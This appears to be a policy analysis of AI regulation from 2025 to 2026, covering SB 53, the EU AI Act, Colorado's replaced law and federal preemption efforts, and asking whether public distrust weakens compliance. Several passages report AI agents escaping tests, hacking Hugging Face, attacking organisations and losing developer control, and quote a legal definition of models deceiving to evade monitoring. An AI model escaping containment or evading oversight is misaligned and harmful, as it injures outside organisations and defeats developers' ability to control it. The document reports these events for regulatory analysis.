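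*When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) examines trucking, where most firms are much less visible. It lists managers' own commitment to obeying the law as a further motive for compliance. Frontier developers are famous, like the mills' owners, but outsiders can see little of what happens inside them, so public pressure may depend on a leak or an accident.

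### Talking first and punishing later

In the early 1990s, the lawyer Ian Ayres and the sociologist John Braithwaite proposed "responsive regulation", which pictures enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion, which should settle most cases. If the company refuses to cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence. Persuasion works partly because the company knows penalties could follow.

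The EU's AI Act fits this design fairly well. The Commission can ask a company for information, evaluate its model, fine it and restrict the model's sale. California's pyramid is much shorter because its frontier AI law provides for fines but not for blocking a release.

In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Makkai found that nursing homes complied better after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. They recommend that inspectors start with dialogue and escalate if a company abuses their trust. Managers who already meant to fix their problems may have got on better with inspectors, which would explain some of the result.

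Regulators may also never move up the pyramid. In *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, Sheehy (2019) blames the design of responsive regulation for failures in Australian aged care and finance. Sheehy quotes the head of an official inquiry, who found that one financial regulator rarely went to court and another never did. Companies would have little reason to fear an AI regulator that rarely or never went to court, and the public would be right to distrust it.

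*Regulating Aged Care*, a comparison of nursing homes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, found that gaming and ritualism were bigger problems than open defiance. Gaming means complying with the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, and ritualism means following the required procedures without pursuing their purpose. An AI developer could do either by publishing a long safety plan that has no influence on its engineers, so open defiance may be the wrong thing to look for.

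### How public distrust could reach a company

Distrust of the regulator could make it less politically risky for a company to defy it. A governor may not want to be seen backing an unpopular agency against a large employer, and customers may not care when such an agency accuses a company of a breach. In the formula, s and R would fall.

A company might also withhold information from a regulator it considers partisan, for fear that officials would leak it or use it in a campaign. This would reduce d. But this effect depends on the company's own distrust, so public opinion would matter only if managers shared it or expected politicians to act on it.

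Distrust could instead improve compliance. People who think the regulator is too weak may watch the company more closely, and journalists, campaigners and prosecutors may do some of the regulator's work. Public anger about a breach would then raise R.

The table gives the right-hand side of the formula, the most a company should be willing to spend on compliance. It assumes that d and s are both 50% and that R is $10 million. The first fine is California's maximum for one violation, and the second is the EU's maximum for a company with $10 billion in annual sales. The other inputs are invented.

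| Situation | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5.25 million | $80 million |
| Distrust halves the chance of punishment | $5.13 million | $42.5 million |
| Anger adds 10% to the loss of reputation | $5.75 million | $80.5 million |
| Both | $5.63 million | $43 million |

A little extra public anger more than offsets a much weaker regulator when fines are small, but the regulator's weakness matters far more when fines are large. Public distrust is therefore more likely to reduce compliance in the EU, where fines are larger, than in California. This assumes that companies respond to fines, which the nursing-home executives apparently did not.

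The research and the AI cases concern different kinds of distrust, which are easy to confuse.

| Who distrusts whom | How compliance could suffer | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The public distrusts the regulator | Politicians stop backing enforcement | No direct study |
| The company distrusts the regulator | It withholds information, or sues instead of negotiating | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon |
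| The regulator distrusts the company | Managers resent it and do the minimum | Australian nursing homes |

### Who signed the EU's code

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code gives a company a simpler way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, but companies that refuse to sign must still meet those duties.

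OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the whole code. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said other parts of the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

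All these companies faced the same regulator and the same European public, so public distrust can't explain why Google signed and Meta did not. Kaplan's complaint suggests that Meta itself distrusted the regulator, since he thought officials had exceeded their powers. But distrust is a hard way to explain xAI's decision. A company that distrusted the regulator in general would probably object most to showing it the risks of its most powerful models, and xAI accepted the chapter that requires this. The cost of the copyright rules is a simpler explanation.

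### The first year of California's law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The bill set no particular standards and only required companies to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review.

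Most of the allegations of breaches come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

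By September the Midas Project was alleging that OpenAI had breached California's AI safety law at least three times, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May OpenAI had published a framework in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and it had assessed both models under an older framework. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not cover loss of control.

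If the allegation is right, OpenAI wrote a document to satisfy the law and went on using the one it already had, which looks more like ritualism than defiance. Nothing in the episode suggests that public opinion of California's regulators influenced this. The framework rules apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue.

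A company can also avoid a breach by promising less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, warned that many developers were quietly walking back their safety commitments, KQED reported. Under a law that holds companies to their own frameworks, a company could therefore lower its standards and still comply fully.

### The breach that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mission Local, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

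The reason lies in the wording. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires all of the following:

- The model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
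- The incident shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

Arnold and Llerena thought that the Hugging Face breach might meet the first two conditions but was unlikely to meet the third. Nobody had been injured, and the financial damage was limited. OpenAI could arguably have stayed silent legally, so its disclosure is weak evidence of whether it would obey a stricter rule.

They also point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A developer could reasonably decide to say less even if it trusted the regulator completely.

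OpenAI limited what outsiders could examine. It let METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, investigate the breach. Mission Local reports that the company confined them to 18 days of activity in June and July, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. Members of Congress who demanded records got little. These limits might reflect distrust of Congress or the state, but a company expecting lawsuits would have wanted them anyway.

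Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, the law does not require outside audits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks while public bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still needs better ways to check those claims and to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. If detection matters as much as the nursing-home study suggests, weak checking alone could explain a good deal of non-compliance.

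OpenAI reacted to the public alarm by asking for a tougher law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had opposed SB 53. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger, or wanted to repair its reputation and hold its rivals to the same rules. Either way, public anger seems to have made the company more willing to accept regulation.

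### California takes OpenAI to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His main claims rest on two laws much older and broader than SB 53, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI was apparently more open with the regulator than with the public. However, the investigators' office had served it with a subpoena in September, which it was legally required to answer.

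The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found both defendants liable for 50 undisclosed incidents and counted each incident as one violation per defendant, the total would be only $250,000. Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations, which could cost far more.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He did not accuse Bonta of partisanship, and he promised to keep working constructively with Bonta's office, though a company being sued has good reason to sound cooperative.

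Such an accusation would have been awkward because, although Bonta is a Democrat, Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His office accused them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users before Bonta filed his case. A company sued by attorneys general from both parties gains little by appealing to one party's distrust of the other.

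### The planned investigations in Europe

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more details, including whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU.

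Both companies replied, which is mild evidence that American developers would respond to a foreign regulator. But they may have replied to avoid a fine, since the AI Act lets the Commission fine a company that refuses such a request or gives misleading answers. The replies are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were.

The Commission may struggle to show that either company broke the rules, because the Act exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources argue that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the companies contest the investigations on this ground, that would not by itself show that they distrust the Commission, because they would be disputing what the law covers.

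### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest case of a company distrusting a government body comes from military purchasing. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked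 the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The rulings concern different laws, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Other developers could still draw an uncomfortable lesson from seeing a company remain under a designation a month after a judge agreed that the government had punished it for what it said.

A company that expects retaliation might stop volunteering information to the government, since officials could use an admitted weakness against it. It might also keep quiet about its disagreements. Under the appeals court's reasoning, a developer's ability to change a model after delivery could count as a security risk. A company that wants government contracts may then be tempted to give up that ability, even though it uses it to fix dangerous faults.

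There is little sign so far that AI companies comply less when the regulator is distrusted. Anthropic sued openly, disclosed Claude's attacks on the three organisations in the summer of 2026, and answered the European Commission. Its dispute with the Pentagon has not visibly made it less open with everyone else, though it may have become more guarded with federal officials in ways that outsiders cannot see.

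The dispute is also weak evidence about public distrust, because Anthropic objected to how the government had treated it and would have done so even if most Americans trusted the Pentagon. The designation was not an AI safety rule either.

### What would show an effect of distrust

None of these cases shows that public distrust reduced a company's compliance. Each has a simpler explanation.

| Case | What the company did | Simpler explanation |
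|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Meta refused to sign; xAI signed one chapter | Legal uncertainty and the cost of the copyright rules |
| SB 53 frameworks | OpenAI allegedly skipped assessments that it had promised | Small fines, ambiguous wording and no required audits |
| OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents | It allegedly disclosed 27 of more than 80 to the public | Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity |
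| California's training-data law | xAI sued to block it | Protection of trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) |
| Supply-chain designation | Anthropic sued | Lost business and a free-speech claim, with distrust probably contributing |

Distrust could still have contributed to any of them, because a company that resents a regulator can cite trade secrets or unclear wording as its reason. Finding out would take confidential interviews like those with the nursing-home executives. Researchers could ask compliance staff how likely they think detection and punishment are, whether they consider the regulator fair, and whether they expect politicians to support it in a dispute. If expected political support predicted compliance after controlling for the other two answers, and varied with the regulator's standing in opinion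 polls, public distrust would probably be affecting compliance.

The researchers would also need a measure of compliance that does not depend on the company's word. An auditor could compare the number of incidents in a developer's internal records with the number the developer reported. The identical definitions in California, New York and Illinois should help. If a scandal damaged trust in one state's regulator, researchers could check whether developers started answering that regulator more slowly or less completely, but not the other two. The initial reports would be less useful, since a company would probably send the same text to all three.

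Any link found between distrust and compliance would be fragile, because there are so few frontier developers that one company's change of legal strategy could produce it. Hospitals and employers that use AI would provide a much larger sample, though they face different rules. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized yearly summaries of reported incidents starting in 2027, so researchers who want to follow a particular company will need confidential access to the reports.

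## What has weakened or ended AI rules since 2025

Since January 2025, several governments have repealed, postponed or rewritten AI rules. A company that dislikes a rule can push for such changes instead of breaking it. If public distrust of regulators contributed to these changes, signs of it should appear in the reasons opponents gave, in how legislators voted or in opinion polls from the time.

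### The order that Trump revoked on his first day

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. It required any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used, to tell the federal government and share its safety test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry.

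Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Congress voted on neither the order nor its repeal. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the developers' reports routine, which would probably have lasted longer than the order if the department had finished it before Biden left office.

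In 2024, most Democrats as well as most Republicans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, yet Kamala Harris would presumably have kept Biden's executive order on AI. The change of president therefore explains the order's revocation more simply than distrust does.

Under Biden, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The Trump administration kept the institute open but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

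### Colorado passes a law that its governor doubts

Colorado's 2024 law, the first broad AI law in any US state, dealt mainly with discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which help to decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use them, had to manage the risk, review their systems every year and let people appeal decisions. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

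The vote was fairly partisan. According to The Sum and Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), the House passed the bill 41–22, with about six Democrats and most Republicans opposed, and the Senate passed it 28–7. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed it "with reservations" and warned of a "complex compliance regime". The attorney general's office, by contrast, told legislators that the bill might not have enough guardrails.

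Colorado also acted alone. The bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had drafted it with a Connecticut senator who had an identical bill, but Connecticut's governor threatened to veto that one. Acting alone strengthened the industry's argument that entrepreneurs would avoid Colorado.

Less than a month after the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser, the people best placed to defend the law, promised to revise it. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that they cited the technology industry's concerns.

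The legislature then failed for two years to agree on the changes. In May 2025, Polis, Weiser, the mayor of Denver and three of the state's members of Congress asked legislators to postpone the law until January 2027. Talks between businesses and consumer advocates failed that spring and again during a special session in August, when legislators moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026. Weiser called the law "really problematic" that month.

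In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that cited Colorado's as an example and said it might force models "to produce false results", according to Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025). The administration also said it would try to restrict federal funding to states that did not comply. Weiser protested the threat to congressional leaders but conceded that the law had much room for improvement, as KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order banning states from creating cumbersome* (2025) reports.

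### xAI sues and the state agrees to wait

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argued that the law would violate its right to free speech by making it change the answers of its model, Grok, to fit the state's views on race. Colorado's law restricted unequal treatment of protected groups, and xAI objected particularly to an exception that allowed such treatment when the aim was to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. xAI also argued that the law regulated business outside Colorado and that its main terms were too vague.

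The complaint about vagueness is the closest the case comes to distrust of the regulator. The legislature had left Weiser to define the terms, and xAI said this invited arbitrary enforcement. But this distrust came from a company rather than the public, and xAI also quoted Weiser's own criticisms of the law to support its case.

On 24 April the federal government joined the lawsuit on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) calls this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's civil rights division,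 said such laws force companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

Weiser agreed to delay enforcement, and all three parties asked the court to suspend the case because the legislature might soon replace the law. On 27 April a magistrate judge ordered Weiser not to enforce it or open an investigation until xAI had asked for an injunction and the court had ruled. He also cannot act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after that ruling.

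The order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, so it could delay enforcement of the new law too. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI has 28 days to file its motion after the attorney general adopts final regulations. He must adopt them by 1 January 2027, the day the new law takes effect. If he does so on 31 December, xAI can wait until 28 January to file, and the court will then need time to decide. The docket showed no motion by mid-November. Colorado will be unable to enforce the new law when it takes effect unless xAI drops its challenge or the court changes the order.

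### What Colorado dropped and kept

Polis had published his own proposal in March, before xAI sued. It came from a working group of technology, business, labour and legal leaders. The group's recommendations were unanimous (Lieberman, *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Legislators introduced the resulting bill on 1 May 2026. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

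The table compares the two laws, drawing mainly on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| Requirement | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact | Deployers | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
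| Explain a system's uses and limits to the businesses that buy it | Developers | Kept |
| Tell people that AI is helping to decide about them | Deployers | Kept |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Deployers | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Correct wrong data and offer a human review | Deployers | Kept, but review only where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days' notice to fix the problem (until 2030) |

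Colorado's AI law no longer requires employers to check whether their software rejects more women than men, though a rejected applicant can still ask for a person to reconsider. The state's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, and the new law sets out how courts should divide fault between the software's developer and the organization that uses it. It also voids contracts that shift a company's own liability for discrimination to someone else. Most hospitals and other health providers are largely exempt.

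### Why Colorado changed its mind

Industry pressure is the best-documented cause. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, credits "extensive pushback by industry" and xAI's lawsuit. The lawsuit can't have started the retreat, because Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised changes nearly two years earlier. It may have helped end the argument, since the alternative to a compromise was now a long court case against the federal government.

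Democrats held the governorship and both chambers throughout, so a change of party cannot explain the outcome. Legislators' distrust of the regulator is also an unlikely explanation, because they gave Weiser's office more work in the same session. They passed a law that requires AI chatbot operators to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and respond to signs of suicide risk. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators must also report to Weiser's office every year.

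Public opinion does not explain the change well either. In the 50-state survey Stanford HAI reported, more people in every state worried about too little federal AI regulation than about too much. No poll appears to have asked Coloradans whether they trusted their attorney general to regulate AI, so distrust could have had some unmeasured influence.

The new law's supporters included groups that usually want stricter rules. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses at the Senate hearing, of whom twelve supported the bill, ten wanted amendments, one was neutral and none opposed it. Both the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the state's main technology trade group were in favour. Consumer advocates may have liked the compromise, or they may have preferred a weak law to one that had never taken effect. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver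 Democrat, said he voted for the bill because some regulation was better than none, although it did "nowhere near enough".

An explanation based on capture would have to account for the civil liberties groups' agreement. EPIC, a privacy group, is more critical in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), arguing that legislators removed important safety and testing requirements and exempted many of the organisations most likely to use the technology.

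The new law may still last longer than the old one. Support among those voting rose from 65% to 90% in the House and from 80% to 97% in the Senate. If state legislatures behave like Congress, that broader support should make repeal less likely.

### Europe postpones its rules for high-risk AI

The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who can borrow money. The rules will require providers to manage risks, use suitable data and keep people in charge. Most of them were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

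The European Commission proposed the delay to the AI Act in November 2025, as part of a wider effort to simplify the EU's digital laws. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The European Parliament and the Council, which had passed the Act, then approved the delay.

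The missing standards made the rules hard to comply with, because nobody had settled how to measure compliance. But late standards alone would have justified only a shorter delay or a lighter first year of enforcement. The Commission also wanted to make European companies more competitive, as those companies had asked.

Distrust of the regulator is unlikely to have caused the EU to postpone parts of its AI Act. In Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States. The EU also kept the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which are the part of the Act closest to an AI safety rule in the strict sense. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, as planned.

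### Congress refuses to override the states

The largest threat to American AI rules has been federal preemption, which could end many state laws at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules and that the United States might lose its lead to China. Senators tied the ban to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

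The Senate was less united than that vote makes it look. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter there, voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Blackburn said the ban could let technology companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives. She wanted Congress to pass its own protections before blocking the states' protections. Forty attorneys general from both parties, including Weiser, also opposed the ban, although EPIC notes that Polis supported it.

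These opponents distrusted the companies and doubted that Congress would replace the state rules it removed. Their distrust helped preserve those rules, as the second view predicts. But state officials also had an interest in keeping their own powers and were well organised.

Supporters of preemption have tried several other routes.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Republican leaders look for another bill to carry the ban | Congress leaves it out of the annual defence bill |
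| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | The order is in force, but it can't repeal a state law |
| June 2026 | Two House members draft a bill with a three-year freeze | Congress has not passed it |
| June 2026 | The White House offers to support online-safety laws in exchange for preemption | Congress has not passed such a deal |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a policy on "ideological" AI | The proposal puts pressure on states without preempting them |

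Quinlan (2025) reported the first of these efforts in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, less than five months after the Senate's vote. The states' defenders had to defeat every attempt, because supporters needed only one win to preempt state enforcement.

Trump's December order created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states. He also told two agencies to look for ways to bypass Congress. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state requirements, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, was to explain how its existing powers apply to AI models.

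The FTC responded in July by proposing to treat a company as deceptive if it secretly distorted a model's answers for ideological reasons. The proposal cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told Stateline that the effect would be "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption" (*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

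The House draft of June 2026 offered more to the states' defenders. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, combined the three-year freeze on state laws with audits of the leading developers. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, which would prevent a future president from ending them by executive order. But a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Unions and consumer advocates also objected, and Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

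A few days later the White House offered Congress another bargain. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reports that in exchange for preempting state AI laws, the administration would accept federal age checks, the Kids Online Safety Act and a law against unauthorised digital copies of people. This answered Blackburn's complaint of the previous year almost exactly, but it also drew new opposition from free speech groups, which disliked the online-safety laws.

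By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a general override of state AI laws. EPIC had contested every federal attempt since December 2025 and argued that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress could still override them, because the Democratic majorities that take over in January may want their own federal standard. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks a national standard has become more likely.

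### California and New York keep their frontier laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish safety plans, report serious incidents, release a report with each new frontier model, and send summaries to the state of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who warn the authorities.

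California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of academics to advise on frontier AI, and they recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a way to report incidents. Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, put those ideas into SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Unlike Colorado's working group, which removed the main duties from a strict law that had already passed, California's group had no existing law to weaken.

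The law survived its first eleven months even though OpenAI had opposed it and Trump had ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. The law's low cost to companies probably helped, since most of those it covers had already published safety plans. Democrats also still controlled the state.

There is little evidence that public trust in the regulator kept SB 53 in place. Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which most Californians probably associate with wildfires and earthquakes rather than AI. Doubts about developers' compliance led to calls for better checks instead of repeal.

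New York's RAISE Act was weakened more before reaching its final form. The legislature passed it in June 2025, by 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order, on condition that legislators amend it. They dropped the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the law closer to California's. They also created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

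The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its survival so far is little evidence that it will last. Colorado's 2024 law also survived for two years, but the state replaced it before it took effect.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act survived partly because their opponents had won most of what they wanted before the bills were signed. Strict rules that a governor vetoes or weakens before signing never take effect in their strict form, so they cannot fail later.

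### Laws that xAI has not stopped

xAI has challenged at least two other state laws without stopping them. A federal court refused to block California's law on disclosing training data, and by April 2026 the company had appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

The other law is Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which creates realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. Companies that break it face penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricted free speech. The Justice Department supported the company, as it had in Colorado.

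Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's "nudification" ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI appealed the same day. The judge remarked that Minnesota had passed the law "democratically and nearly unanimously" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*).

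The same company, with the same federal support, got Colorado's law paused but not Minnesota's. The most important difference is probably that Minnesota's attorney general defended the law, while Colorado's agreed to wait for a replacement law. Minnesota's law also protects victims whom voters can easily picture, and few people will publicly defend the product it bans.

States have kept passing new AI rules. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly doing so, even though Trump had warned them against it six months before.

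### Cases and causes

| Case | Outcome | Main causes | Evidence of public distrust of the regulator | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | New president; easy to undo | Most Republicans and most Democrats lacked confidence | Changes of government decide |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Replaced by a narrower one | Industry pressure; leaders' own doubts; perhaps the lawsuit | None found | Organised interests decide |
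| EU rules for high-risk AI | Postponed | Late standards; companies' requests; competitiveness | None found; the EU was fairly well trusted | Organised interests decide |
| Federal ban on state AI laws | Rejected by the Senate | Opposition from state officials; distrust of companies | Doubt that Congress would act, not distrust of state regulators | Distrust creates demand, together with organised interests |
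| SB 53 in California | In force | Low cost; stable party control | Doubts about compliance led to calls for a stronger law | Organised interests decide; distrust creates demand |
| RAISE Act in New York | Weakened, then signed | Governor's conditions; industry campaign | None found | Organised interests decide; perhaps deserved distrust |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | In force, under appeal | Near-unanimous support; a late lawsuit | None found | None clearly |

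None of these cases clearly supports the view that rules last only if the public trusts the regulator. Biden's order comes closest, but a change of president would have ended it anyway. The cases fit best with the view that organised interests and changes of government decide whether rules last. Of these two factors, only organised interests explain the state laws, because Democrats governed Colorado, California and New York throughout and the three laws still had different outcomes.

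Colorado and the EU weakened or postponed rules that bound thousands of employers, banks and other organisations. Those rules cost more people more money than the laws binding a few frontier developers, so the developers had many allies in opposing them. This also complicates Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake tend to win, which implies that the frontier laws should have been the easiest to weaken after they passed. A frontier law that imposed serious costs might fare worse than SB 53 has.

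Seven cases are too few to rule out an effect of distrust, even a large one. Suppose four rules with trusted regulators each have a 10% chance of failing within two years, and four with distrusted regulators each have a 20% chance. Distrust would double the risk, but the distrusted group would have more failures only about 44% of the time. In most of the other cases the two groups would tie, often with no failures.

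The real cases are even less informative. They are not independent, since the Trump administration took part in most of the American ones and xAI sued to stop two of the state laws. No one has measured how much the public trusts the officials who enforce these laws in Colorado, California, New York or Minnesota. Opponents may also not mention distrust that helped them, because a lobbyist who argues that a law is too expensive doesn't need to add that voters distrust the regulator.

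## Which design features make a rule trusted and hard to repeal

Organised interests explain most of what has happened to AI rules since 2025 better than public trust does, so a design feature may raise trust in a rule without making it last longer, or the reverse. Researchers have run good experiments on trust in regulators, but the evidence about how long rules last comes mostly from individual cases.

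### Independence from elected leaders

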